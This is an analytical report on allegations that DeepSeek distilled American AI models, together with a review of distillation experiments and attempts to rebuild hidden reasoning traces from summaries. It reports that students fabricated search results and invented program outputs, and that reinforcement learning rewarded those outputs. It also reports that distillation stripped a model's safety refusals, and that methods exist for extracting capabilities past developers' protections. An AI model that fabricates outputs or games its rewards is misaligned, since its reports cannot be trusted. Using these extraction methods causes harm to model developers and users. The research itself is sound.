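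The agencies also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* describes this as the sharpest line in the advisory. The figure comes from DeepSeek's V3 report, where DeepSeek said that it covered only the official training run and excluded earlier research and experiments, including those on data. It is therefore wrong to quote the figure as the whole cost of V3 or R1, even if DeepSeek used no distilled data.

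Some of the details suggest hasty drafting. Moonshot's list of sources includes gpt-oss-20b, which has a permissive licence, so training on its outputs would not ordinarily count as unauthorised distillation. DeepSeek's list includes "GPT-4 Nano", but OpenAI never released a model of that name, though it did release GPT-4.1 nano. These mistakes don't make the main accusation false, but the lists need checking.

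### Checking the dates

Most of the models in DeepSeek's list did not exist when it released R1. DeepSeek later published new versions of both R1 and V3, and the table gives the first version released after each American model.

| Model on the agencies' list | Release | First DeepSeek version to follow |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | V3 (December 2024) and the original R1 (January 2025) |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | The same |
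| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | V3-0324 (24 March 2025) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | April 2025 | R1-0528 (28 May 2025) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | R1-0528, six days later |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | V3.1 (21 August 2025) |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | V3.1, 16 days later |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | V3.1, two weeks later |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | V3.2-Exp, the same day, then V3.2 (1 December 2025) |

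("GPT-4 Mini" could mean GPT-4o mini, from July 2024, or GPT-4.1 mini, from April 2025.)

If "R1 and V3" means the two families of models, later versions explain most of the list. DeepSeek could have used Claude 3.7 and the Gemini previews for R1-0528, the last model it released under the R1 name. It could have used Grok 4 for V3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for V3.2. But the agencies date the distillation to "between late 2024 and mid-2025", and Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 came out in August or September 2025. Either the campaign lasted longer than the agencies say, or some of the models don't belong on the list. The dates in MiniMax's entry also conflict, because Google released Gemini 3 Pro three weeks after MiniMax released M2, though an update to M2 that December could explain this.

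For the original R1, the list includes only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps GPT-4o mini, none of which is a reasoning model. In DeepSeek's tests GPT-4o scored 9.3% on the 2024 AIME, so R1 can't have got its 79.8% by imitating GPT-4o's solutions. GPT-4o's answers could have made R1 better at writing letters or answering legal questions, which fits the skills the agencies name.

The agencies don't list o1, the model most people have in mind when they say DeepSeek copied OpenAI. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning traces while DeepSeek was training R1. DeepSeek might have got around this with prompts that exposed some of the reasoning, but nobody has published evidence that it did. Google showed the raw traces of Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking from December 2024, but DeepSeek already had its own reasoning model by then. It had put a preview of R1 online, with its reasoning visible, on 20 November.

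### How DeepSeek and China answered

DeepSeek gave its main answer during peer review of the Nature paper, before OpenAI's memo and the advisory. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that DeepSeek's researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models. In the *Supplementary Information*, they added that they had not intentionally included OpenAI-generated text in the "cooldown" phase, the last part of V3-Base's initial training. They said any such text had come from ordinary web crawling and might have indirectly given the model knowledge from other models.

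This denial covers reasoning examples and V3-Base's initial training. It doesn't clearly cover the answers about writing, translation and facts in V3's fine-tuning data, some of which DeepSeek reused for R1. A company that had trained on GPT-4o's answers to everyday questions could truthfully have told the referees the same things, though DeepSeek may simply have been answering the question they asked.

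The supplement includes an experiment that supports the denial. DeepSeek took Qwen2-Math-7B, a small Alibaba model released in August 2024, a month before o1-preview, and trained it by reinforcement learning for about 10,000 steps. It scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for the version that Alibaba had tuned to follow instructions. The base model's training data could not have included any of o1's reasoning, so reinforcement learning must be able to improve reasoning without it. But the score is far below R1's 79.8%, and the experiment rules out only o1 as a source, since the web already held plenty of step-by-step solutions written by GPT-4 by August 2024.

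That also affects how to interpret R1-Zero's success. According to the supplement, R1-Zero started from V3-Base, before the fine-tuning that produced V3. This contradicts Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*, which suggests that V3-Base had also received traditional supervised training and that this could have contributed to R1-Zero's success. But DeepSeek acknowledges that V3-Base's training data included a great deal of worked reasoning from the web. Reinforcement learning can only reward solutions that a model can already produce occasionally, and V3-Base may have learned some of them from solutions written by OpenAI's models.

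Other laboratories' attempts to reproduce R1 are better evidence, since they don't depend on DeepSeek's word. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who reviewed the paper, said he couldn't be completely sure R1 had not trained on OpenAI's examples, but he thought the replications suggested that DeepSeek's recipe was good enough without them. Even if he is right, DeepSeek could still have used them.

Only the training data could settle the matter, and DeepSeek has released just samples of it. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* defends its author's commentary in *Discover Artificial Intelligence*, which criticised the Nature paper for its opaque disclosure of training data. The *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, covers DeepSeek's models more generally and quotes the company as saying that it also licenses data from outside suppliers. A supplier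 could sell DeepSeek text written by GPT-4o without DeepSeek asking for it or knowing.

The Chinese government answered the advisory the next day. Mao Ning, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, urged the US to avoid "unfounded accusations or smears" and credited China's progress to its own technological strength (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). The Commerce Ministry called the allegations groundless, but it also described distillation as a common and neutral practice that American companies use themselves, and it threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state-owned Global Times).

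Distillation is common, but that does not show that DeepSeek had the American companies' permission for it. Neither ministry discussed particular models or dates, even though the dates are the weakest part of the agencies' case. Both governments also had reasons to shape their statements for an audience, as Trump and Xi were due to meet later that month.

### What is established about R1

DeepSeek's staff probably collected outputs from American models. OpenAI, Anthropic and the three agencies all say so, and the two companies can see their own traffic. Anthropic has published its own account of DeepSeek's queries. DeepSeek has not denied the claim in any detail. The accounts may not be fully independent, because the agencies could have relied on the companies' records. The evidence is much better for 2025 and after than for the months before R1, for which there is only the Microsoft story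 and the agencies' statement that the campaign began by late 2024.

It isn't established that DeepSeek trained the original R1 on outputs it had deliberately collected from OpenAI's models. By DeepSeek's own account, R1 did learn from some OpenAI-generated text through V3-Base, but so did most models trained on the web at the time. Deliberate distillation from OpenAI is unlikely to explain R1's mathematical reasoning, because OpenAI had hidden o1's traces, GPT-4o was far too weak at mathematics to be the teacher, and R1-Zero provides a good alternative explanation. It is unclear whether R1's writing and general answers were distilled from OpenAI. DeepSeek could easily have bought GPT-4o answers in bulk and mixed them into V3's fine-tuning data, but only DeepSeek knows whether it did. The agencies' case is more plausible for later versions of R1 and V3.

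There is no sign that OpenAI's training recipe leaked. The advisory comes closest to alleging a leak when it lists "reinforcement learning" and "supervised fine-tuning optimization" among what Chinese companies distilled. The agencies don't explain these phrases, which could refer to asking a model for training examples or for help with training code, and neither would reveal how OpenAI trained o1.

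DeepSeek's history also points to independent work. It published its reinforcement learning algorithm in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview. While developing R1, it tried grading each step of the reasoning and searching through possible solutions as game-playing programs do, but gave up on both. Its first experiments with small models also failed. A company that knew how OpenAI had trained o1 would have had less reason to try so many approaches that failed, although nobody outside OpenAI knows whether o1's training used any of them.

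Mark Chen, a senior research executive at OpenAI, seemed to agree. On 28 January 2025, the same day Sacks spoke of substantial evidence of distillation, Chen publicly congratulated DeepSeek and wrote that it had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1.

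## Experiments that trained models on exposed reasoning

Outsiders can run their own distillation experiments, although they can't check what DeepSeek trained R1 on. Since late 2024 several groups have trained openly available models on other models' reasoning and published the sample sizes and scores. About a thousand well-chosen traces were enough to make a capable student model much better at competition mathematics.

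### Copying style and copying skill

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) suggested that distillation was a poor way to catch up with a leading model. It examined open models trained to imitate commercial ones such as ChatGPT. The open models picked up the commercial models' style and became better at following instructions, but they fell short on facts, programming and problem solving. Human raters had trouble noticing the gap. The paper concluded that a company could protect its lead by building a stronger base model, which is the model produced by initial training on huge amounts of text.

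By early 2025, some teachers had begun to show long reasoning traces, and the open models that served as students had become much better at mathematics. Either change could explain why distillation started to work, so it helps to keep the student the same and vary only the text. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) did this in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, using Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). They trained one copy on short worked solutions from a public collection and another on about 4,600 long traces from QwQ, Alibaba's open reasoning model.

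Training on the short solutions lowered the student's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 84.8% to 70.4%, while training on the traces raised it to 89.2%. On the harder 2024 AIME, the score fell from 16.7% to 13.3% with the short solutions and rose to 40.0% with the traces. AIME has only 30 questions, so the drop is one question and the rise is seven. The copy trained on traces also wrote far more, averaging about 15,900 tokens per AIME problem, up from 825 before training. A better student therefore can't be the whole explanation, because this one improved only when the training text included the long working.

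*The Distillation Game* (2026) compares training on reasoning with training on answers alone, using a much smaller student model, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the student scored 3.4% after training on questions and answers alone, and between 52% and 55% after training on reasoning from GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash. Some of that gain may come from learning the answer format, since the untrained student scored only 0.8%, which suggests that it wasn't presenting its answers as the test required. On a harder set of competition problems, training on reasoning added between one and five points over answers alone.

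### How many traces it takes

The best-known small experiment used traces that Google was then showing to anyone. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, collected 59,029 questions and had Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking answer each one. They threw out badly formatted examples and then every question that either of two Qwen models could already solve, which left 24,496. From these they drew questions across about 50 subjects, favouring those with long traces, until they had 1,000. (They let 384 examples from sources they trusted skip some of the filtering.)

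Training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the 1,000 traces took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips. The model's AIME score rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, compared with 60.0% for the teacher and 44.6% for o1-preview. On GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions, its score rose from 49.0% to 56.6%. The group then raised the trained student's AIME score to 56.7% with a simple change to how it ran. When the model was about to stop reasoning, their software added the word "Wait" to its trace, and the model continued and sometimes caught its own mistake.

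The choice of examples mattered a lot. Training on a thousand traces picked at random gave 36.7%. Training on all 59,000 gave 53.3%, one more correct answer than the chosen thousand, but took 394 hours of chip time instead of 7. The choice of teacher mattered too. On AIME 2025, a fairer test because it took place after s1 was released, the student scored 26.7% without the "Wait" trick. When the group had R1 answer the same 1,000 questions and retrained the student on those answers, the student scored 50.0% on the same test.

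DeepSeek trained several Qwen and Llama models on the 800,000 examples it had assembled for R1, without using reinforcement learning on these students. Muennighoff and colleagues report that the 32-billion-parameter Qwen student scored 94.3% on MATH-500 and the 70-billion-parameter Llama student 94.5%, while s1 scored 93.0% after training on 1,000 examples. The gap on AIME is unclear because their paper lists the Qwen student's score as 72.6% in one place and 58.3% in another, without explaining the difference. With 799,000 more examples, the Qwen student therefore scored between 2 and 16 points higher than s1 on that exam.

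Huang, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *O1 Replication Journey*, tried to distil o1 two months after its release. OpenAI was hiding the traces, so, according to *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024), they prompted o1-mini to expand its summaries into something like the full reasoning. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-72B on tens of thousands of the results, and it solved 13 of the 30 AIME questions. The paper's subtitle refers to surpassing o1-preview, but o1-preview solved only one fewer, and the teacher, o1-mini, solved 21. The group did not list how Qwen did before training alongside these scores, so it is unclear how much the distillation added.

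In the largest of these experiments, *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 trials to find out what makes a good set of traces. Their final set has 1.2 million traces, with 16 attempts at each question, and they used it to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model's AIME score rose from 15.0% before training to 34.0% with 12,000 traces, 54.3% with 100,000 and 69.0% with all 1.2 million. Both of the roughly tenfold increases in traces helped, though the second raised the score less than the first. Across 12 tests, the final model averaged 55.3%, compared with 42.9% for DeepSeek's own distilled model of the same size.

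| Experiment | Teacher | Student's parameters | Examples | AIME 2024, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 32 billion | 1,000 | 26.7% to 50.0% |
| Li and colleagues | R1 | 32 billion | 17,000 | 16.7% to 56.7% |
| Huang and colleagues | o1-mini | 72 billion | Tens of thousands | Not given; 43.3% after |
| DeepSeek | R1 | 32 billion | 800,000 | Not given; 72.6% or 58.3% after |
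| DeepSeek | R1 | 7 billion | 800,000 | Not given; 51.3% after |
| Guha and colleagues | QwQ-32B | 7 billion | 1.2 million | 15.0% to 69.0% |

The scores are not precise enough to rank these experiments closely. The first two rows use the same student model, but one group measured its score before training at 26.7% and the other at 16.7%. Despite this noise, the scores still show that a few thousand traces greatly improve a 32-billion-parameter student, while a 7-billion-parameter student needs many more to reach a similar score.

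Later experiments used larger teachers and students. *SCALE* (2025) describes training students of up to 72 billion parameters on just 800 traces, and *Compress-Distill* (2026) uses a teacher with 397 billion parameters and students of up to 20 billion. R1 has 671 billion parameters. If a company distils a rival's model into a student of R1's size, that student will be far larger than those in these experiments and may have much less left to learn.

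### What a thousand traces cost

The 1,000 examples in s1 average about 4,700 tokens, or 4.7 million in all. If the teacher's developer charged $10 per million output tokens, the whole set would cost $47. At 20 requests a minute, the limit that OpenAI set for o1-preview, collecting it would take 50 minutes.

That sum leaves out most of the cost, because Muennighoff and colleagues used the length of the traces to decide which questions to keep and so had to generate all 59,029 traces first. At an average of 3,600 tokens each, the traces total about 213 million tokens, which would cost $2,125 at the same price and take two days of requests. Training the student took 7 chip-hours, or about $20 if an H100 rents for $3 an hour. The group has published the finished set, so someone who downloads it pays only the $20 for training.

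Larger sets are still cheap by the standards of AI companies. DeepSeek's 800,000 examples contain about 4.3 billion tokens and would cost $43,000. Guha and colleagues measured an average of about 11,600 tokens in a sample of their traces. At that average, all 1.2 million traces would contain 13.9 billion tokens and cost $139,000. They could avoid paying this because anyone can download and run QwQ. By comparison, the first version of R1 needed millions of attempts in reinforcement learning.

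### Structure against content

To find out which part of a trace helps a student model learn, Li and colleagues took 4,618 traces in which QwQ had reached the right answer and altered them in various ways. They trained a fresh copy of the 32-billion-parameter student on each altered set. Some alterations changed the content, such as by making numbers wrong. Others changed the structure. For these, the researchers had another model split each trace into steps, then shuffled the steps, deleted them, or replaced them with steps from other problems. The table gives the student's average score on four mathematics tests.

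| Training set | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (untrained student) | 56.7% |
| Intact traces | 66.3% |
| Traces that end in a wrong answer | 63.1% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| Sentences with words like "wait" removed | 63.0% |
| A third of the steps shuffled | 62.3% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All steps deleted, leaving only the written-up solution | 49.5% |
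| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5% |

A student model can evidently learn a good deal from reasoning traces with wrong arithmetic. Replacing 70% of the digits produced statements like 1 + 1 = 3 throughout the traces, yet the student kept more than half of its gain. Shuffling every step eliminated the gain, even though each step was still sound. The student trained on shuffled traces learned the typical phrases of reasoning but not how to order the steps. More than 92% of its responses opened with a word like "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider.

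The claim in the paper's subtitle, that structure matters and content does not, is too strong. Randomising every digit did more harm than any change to the structure. Shuffling a third of the steps lowered the score by 4.0 points, about the same as randomising 70% of the digits, so moderate damage of either kind is tolerable. A trace that ends in a wrong answer may also still consist mostly of correct steps. A safer reading is that the student needs steps that follow from one another but can learn despite many errors within them.

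Other groups' results fit this reading. Only 53.6% of the traces in s1 were correct. Guha and colleagues tried many ways to filter out bad answers and found that none clearly beat keeping everything. When they stripped the self-correction from 12,000 traces, the student's average fell from 51.4% to 26.3%, which seems to conflict with the table. But this also cut the average trace from 11,593 tokens to 328, so they had removed nearly all of the reasoning, as Li and colleagues did when they deleted every step.

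Someone who wants to copy a model therefore doesn't have to check the collected traces or keep the teacher's exact words. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) describes editing traces and then choosing among them according to how the student responds. On questions that require combining several pieces of evidence, four students from two model families learned more from the edited traces than from the originals. The strongest model also isn't always the best teacher. Across the 12 tests that Guha and colleagues ran, R1 averaged 65.3% and QwQ averaged 64.2%, but QwQ's traces produced better students.

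### What the students did not pick up

Training on traces has changed the results for problem solving, but the 2023 finding still holds for knowledge of facts, which doesn't transfer well. Huang and colleagues trained a general-purpose 72-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 10,750 examples of mathematical reasoning in English and Chinese. Three experts rated its answers to planning questions higher than before, and it was a little better at rejecting false assumptions in questions. But its accuracy on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, fell from 10.6% to 10.4%, and it sometimes pretended to use a search engine and made up the results.

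The students can also fail when a problem's details change. Guha and colleagues gave distilled models several versions of a simple puzzle that differ in their details but need the same reasoning. Their 32-billion-parameter student got nearly every attempt right on two versions and nearly every attempt wrong on another. The scores of o1-preview and o3-mini varied much less. A student that matches its teacher on AIME may therefore be less reliable elsewhere.

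Training on the 1.2 million traces also removed much of the caution that Alibaba had trained into the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Before the training, the model gave fully harmful responses to 14.5% of a set of 400 dangerous requests, and afterward it did so for 55.5%. The traces covered mathematics, programming and science, and included no examples of refusing. The result supports OpenAI's argument that a distilled model can have a teacher's skills without its safeguards, although here the student lost its own safeguards.

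A distilled student can sometimes surpass its teacher. Huang and colleagues argue that it never can, and the mathematics scores above roughly fit their claim. But Guha and colleagues had R1 classify US Supreme Court opinions as conservative, liberal or neither, five times each, and kept only the traces that agreed with the majority. A small Qwen model trained on these traces was right 81.9% of the time, compared with 73.9% for R1 and 27.1% for the Qwen model before training. The majority vote had filtered out some of R1's mistakes, so the student learned from answers that were better than R1's typical ones.

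### Whether the student already had the ability

Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that the 1,000 reasoning traces only activated an ability the student already had. The student had seen a great deal of reasoning among the trillions of tokens in its initial training, which would explain why so few examples were enough. If so, a rival gains less from the teacher than the scores suggest, and could have got much of the improvement by other means.

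Li and colleagues have some evidence for this. They let untrained students answer each problem many times and used a checker that knew the correct answers to pick the best attempt. One attempt by a trained student was about as good as the best of 2 to 16 attempts by the same model before training, so the untrained student could already find many of the solutions, but not reliably. Llama-3.1-8B, which solved under 10% of a set of olympiad problems even with eight attempts, improved very little after training on 17,000 traces. *Towards Thinking-Optimal Scaling of Test-Time Compute for LLM Reasoning* (2025) also supports this. Its 32-billion-parameter student started from 1,300 examples and then improved by training on its own shortest correct solutions. On most tests it beat a student trained on 3,900 distilled traces.

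Muennighoff and colleagues had the untrained student answer each question up to 64 times and took the most common answer, but it still couldn't match s1. Both this result and Li and colleagues' apparently conflicting one make sense if the student could produce the right answer but usually gave a different one. Voting works only if the right answer is the most common, whereas Li and colleagues' checker needs it to appear just once.

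The larger experiments are harder to explain this way. When Guha and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100,000 traces, its score rose from 43.2% to 83.8% on MATH-500 and from 4.7% to 37.0% on AIME. Nearly the same model had barely improved when Li and colleagues trained it on 17,000. The tests differ, and Llama might find more solutions without this training if it had hundreds of attempts. Still, it seems likely that a small set of traces mostly brings out what a strong student can already do, while a large set also teaches a weak student something new.

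### What the experimenters learned about the teachers

None of these groups reports learning how its teacher was made. Muennighoff and colleagues had 59,029 traces from Gemini and knew each one's length and whether its answer was right. They don't describe Google's training questions, graders or algorithm, and didn't need to know them. They describe an early version of QwQ as a model "without disclosed methodology". Li and colleagues used that version as a teacher, Guha and colleagues used its successor, and both trained good student models while Alibaba's methods stayed private.

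The experimenters weren't trying to find out how the teacher models were trained, so the fact that they reported no clues is only weak evidence that the traces contain none. It does show that copying the ability doesn't depend on finding such clues. The experimenters learned which questions to ask, how many times to ask them and which teacher to use when building a good training set for a student model. Guha and colleagues had to work this out by trial and error, and they say reasoning models are difficult to build because there are no public recipes for the leading ones.

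Huang and colleagues first tried to work out for themselves how a model like o1 could learn to reason, using a search through possible solutions to produce examples of mistakes and corrections. In the second part of their project, they instead prompted o1-mini and used ordinary fine-tuning to train a model on its responses. This was easier and it worked, but they published it partly as a warning. They argue that a laboratory that relies on this approach does not develop the researchers or methods to go further by itself, and has to wait for someone else to build the next teacher model.

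## Experiments that had only answers and summaries

A company that wants to distil a model whose reasoning traces are hidden has only its own questions, the model's answers and usually a summary of the reasoning. Huang and colleagues had o1-mini expand its own summaries, but this works only if the teacher model complies, and a developer can train a model to refuse. More recent experiments use a separate model to fill in the missing reasoning.

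### Rebuilding the reasoning

Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, trained a model to write plausible reasoning for answers that came without any. They chose a model with public traces to stand in for the teacher. This stand-in answered 10,000 questions, and another model shortened each trace into a summary that resembled OpenAI's in length and style. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters then learned to produce the trace from the question, summary and answer. They used the same loss as in distillation, but conditioned each token's probability on the summary and answer as well as the question.

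The group then spent $173 collecting summaries and answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini for another 10,000 questions. The Qwen model wrote a trace for each question, and the group fine-tuned student models on these rebuilt traces together with GPT-5.4 mini's answers.

One problem is to find the number k that makes ka + b parallel to a − 3b, where a = (1, 2) and b = (−3, 2). GPT-5.4 mini's summary lists the steps without carrying any of them out. Its answer gives the algebra in a few lines and ends with k = −1/3. The rebuilt trace, which may be nothing like GPT-5.4 mini's hidden trace, starts with what it means for two vectors to be parallel, then sets up and solves an equation, and finally returns to the definition to confirm that a negative multiple counts.

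Zhang and colleagues also used R1 as the teacher because its traces are public, which let them compare rebuilt traces with real ones. The rebuilt traces averaged about 5,000 tokens, compared with 6,100 for R1's own, and scored 53 out of 100 on a measure of token overlap. But the stand-in was a small model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, so the Qwen model had already learned R1's style indirectly. The resemblance to GPT-5.4 mini's traces could be much weaker.

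Zhang and colleagues don't think this matters, because a trace only has to be useful for training a student. But the false starts and turns of phrase in a rebuilt trace come from the stand-in, so they are not evidence of how OpenAI trained the teacher, GPT-5.4 mini.

### What the students gained

A Llama student with 8 billion parameters scored 42.1% on MATH-500 before any of this training. After training on the rebuilt traces, it scored 52.4%, while a copy trained on GPT-5.4 mini's summaries and answers scored 16.4%. Most of the 36-point difference comes from the second copy's drop of about 26 points, and the rest from the first copy's gain of about 10.

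The table includes a 7-billion-parameter Qwen student and a second test, JEEBench, which has problems in physics, chemistry and mathematics. The "small stand-in" is the 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1.

| Training text | Llama, MATH-500 | Qwen, MATH-500 | Llama, JEEBench | Qwen, JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned student) | 42.1% | 71.2% | 16.6% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 13.0% | 68.4% | 6.3% | 27.6% |
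| Its summaries and answers | 16.4% | 19.8% | 5.5% | 1.6% |
| Rebuilt traces, with R1 as stand-in | 52.4% | 76.0% | 19.9% | 43.7% |
| R1's own traces | 59.6% | 72.2% | 23.8% | 43.7% |
| Rebuilt traces, with the small stand-in | 48.3% | 73.2% | 16.8% | 31.6% |
| The small stand-in's own traces | 48.8% | 63.2% | 11.3% | 19.7% |

Fine-tuning on answers can lower a student's score because the student learns to write like the examples, and if they are brief, it stops working problems out. Part of the drop may also come from changes in how it formats its answers. The Qwen student's score on a programming test fell from 28.9% to 0.0% after training on summaries and answers, which suggests that it no longer wrote code in a form the test could run. Training on R1's answers did no such harm to Llama, which then scored 44.0% on MATH-500.

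The method looks weaker when compared with training on R1's own traces. Llama learned more from those, which are public and require no requests to OpenAI, than from the traces rebuilt from GPT-5.4 mini. Qwen scored 4 points higher on MATH-500 with the rebuilt traces but no higher on JEEBench. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that R1 is about as capable as GPT-5.4 mini, and they expect rebuilding to be useful when the teacher is much stronger than any model with public traces.

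The small stand-in is a better test of that case because it had little ability of its own to pass on. Traces rebuilt with its help raised the students' scores by 0.2 to 6.2 points over the untuned models. These gains are modest, and on MATH-500, Llama did just as well with the small model's own traces.

With R1 as the teacher, the effect of rebuilt traces can be compared with that of real ones. Traces rebuilt with the small stand-in raised Llama's MATH-500 score from 42.1% to 50.2%, while R1's real traces raised it to 59.6%. Qwen's JEEBench score rose from 28.3% to 36.3% with rebuilt traces and to 43.7% with real ones. In both cases, rebuilt traces produced about half the gain of real traces, though for Llama on JEEBench they produced all of it.

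Without the summaries, most of the improvement disappeared. Llama scored 44.8% on MATH-500 and Qwen 29.7% on JEEBench, each less than 3 points above the untuned model. Zhang and colleagues call rebuilding from answers alone "still effective" compared with fine-tuning on the answers, which had made Qwen worse. The summaries seem to contain much of what a model would have learned from the hidden trace. A developer therefore protects its model considerably better by showing no summary, as OpenAI did for API customers when it released o1, than by showing a detailed one.

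The Qwen student did better on MATH-500 with more data. It scored 67.0%, below its untuned score, with 5,000 questions to GPT-5.4 mini, and 80.8% with 15,000. Training on the rebuilt traces did not improve programming. Qwen scored 28.9% on the programming test both before and after, and Llama's score fell from 13.1% to 10.0%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the rebuilt reasoning was too much like the working for a maths problem.

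### Distillation followed by reinforcement learning

Zhang and colleagues tested their students straight after fine-tuning. A company trying to build a leading model would probably follow this with reinforcement learning, as DeepSeek did with R1, so Javaheri and colleagues tested the effect of that extra step. They compared distillation with reinforcement learning on the same mathematics questions and, for students with up to 3 billion parameters, also tried one after the other. They didn't have enough computing power to do this with larger students.

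Reinforcement learning alone usually beat distillation alone, and the combination beat both. Llama-3.2-3B's average score on three mathematics tests rose from 2.2% to 19.8% after distillation, 24.3% after reinforcement learning, and 30.5% after distillation followed by reinforcement learning. Google's Gemma 2B showed a similar pattern, scoring 21.5% with the combination and 14.7% with reinforcement learning alone. But for the Qwen students, starting with distillation added at most 1.3 points. Qwen models improve so readily under reinforcement learning, sometimes even with meaningless rewards, that it is hard to tell what anything else contributes.

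In one case, distillation outperformed reinforcement learning, with a score of 84.7% compared with 79.3%. Qwen2.5-Math-7B tended to answer questions by writing a Python program and making up its output. The invented output was often right, so reinforcement learning strengthened this tendency. Distillation removed the tendency, using teacher traces that contained no programs.

To explain why the combination works, Javaheri and colleagues use a measure called pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a question is correct. If a model has probability p of solving a question on each attempt, then

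pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

In the experiments, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 more than distillation did, while distillation raised pass@k more when k was large. On a two-question test, a model that always solves the first question and never solves the second scores 50% however many attempts it gets. A model that solves the first 60% of the time and the second 2% of the time has a pass@1 of only 31%, but its pass@128 is 96%, because a 2% chance per attempt gives a 92% chance of at least one success in 128 attempts. After distillation, the student could solve more questions at least occasionally, even though it still got many of them wrong.

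The difference comes from whose texts each method learns from. If T(x) is the probability that the teacher writes a text x, and S(x) the probability that the student does, then distillation reduces, on average,

Σ T(x) log [T(x) / S(x)]

where the sum runs over all possible texts. The weight in front is the teacher's probability, so the student pays heavily for treating any of the teacher's usual solutions as nearly impossible. A solution to which the student gives a one-in-a-million chance adds 13.8 to its loss. The student therefore spreads its probability over all of the teacher's approaches, including some that it can't yet carry out reliably. Javaheri and colleagues show that a common form of reinforcement learning is equivalent to reducing

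Σ S(x) log [S(x) / C(x)]

where C is an imaginary perfect teacher that strongly favours correct solutions. The weight is now the student's own probability, so a correct solution that the student never writes has no effect on the training.

DeepSeek's algorithm, which this team also used, shows that limit clearly. If all 16 attempts at a question fail, every score equals the group's average and the model learns nothing from the question. A student with a 2% chance of success per attempt succeeds at least once in 28% of 16-attempt groups, while one with a 0.01% chance does so in about 0.2%. Distillation can raise a student's chance on a question from the lower level to the higher one, and reinforcement learning can then make the student reliable at it.

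A useful starting trace can come from an expert's written solution instead of a commercial model. *Didactic to Constructive* (2026) describes a method that expands such solutions into detailed reasoning close to the student's own way of writing, then trains the student to concentrate on the experts' insights. With fewer than 1,000 solutions, the method raised the pass@k of several Qwen models by 10% to 25%. Li and colleagues had found that short worked solutions made a Qwen student worse, so the improvement seems to come from the expansion.

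### Rebuilt traces against full traces

Javaheri and colleagues rebuilt traces with a simpler method than Zhang's. They gave the summaries and answers to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a weak model with no special training for the task. In their first test the teacher was an open 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, so they could train one copy of a Llama student on the full traces and another on the rebuilt ones.

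| Llama student's training | GSM8K | Minerva Math | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full traces | 33.4% | 13.7% | 12.4% |
| Rebuilt traces | 24.0% | 10.3% | 10.4% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 40.7% | 17.3% | 14.8% |
| Full traces, then reinforcement learning | 48.7% | 23.6% | 19.4% |
| Rebuilt traces, then reinforcement learning | 36.7% | 22.5% | 21.0% |

Before reinforcement learning, the student trained on full traces did better on every test than the one trained on rebuilt traces. Afterwards the two were about level on Minerva Math and MATH-500, and both were well ahead of a student trained only with reinforcement learning. On the easier GSM8K problems, the student trained on rebuilt traces scored 12 points below the one trained on full traces, and also below the one trained only with reinforcement learning. Javaheri and colleagues put more weight on the hard tests, because a company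 would distil another model to gain abilities its own lacks. A second round of training on traces and reinforcement learning, with harder questions, closed the gap on GSM8K but opened one of about 2 points on the hard tests.

The group then used Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6 as teachers. They also had the full hidden traces for Claude and GPT, which they got through a security flaw that they reported to the companies. After reinforcement learning, students first trained on rebuilt traces again did about as well on the hard tests as students first trained on the full traces.

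Two control experiments support the group's explanation. Training on solutions that the weak model wrote without seeing any summaries gave no advantage after reinforcement learning, so the useful information must have come from the teacher. Training on the open teacher's summaries without expanding them gave no lasting advantage either, so although the summaries contained what the student needed, it could not learn from them in that form.

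These results are still a narrow basis for the claim in the paper's title, *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, because they rest on one student, Llama-3.2-3B. The Qwen students performed the same with full traces, rebuilt traces or no distillation, and two models from other families were too weak for the test. The Llama student may also have been too small to benefit from what was special about the commercial teachers. After reinforcement learning, its average was 28.8% with full traces from GPT-5 mini and 29.1% with those from Claude, slightly below the 30.5% it reached with traces from the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. If a student performs about equally well with any of these teachers, its performance may also not reflect what a summary leaves out.

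### OpenAI's comparison

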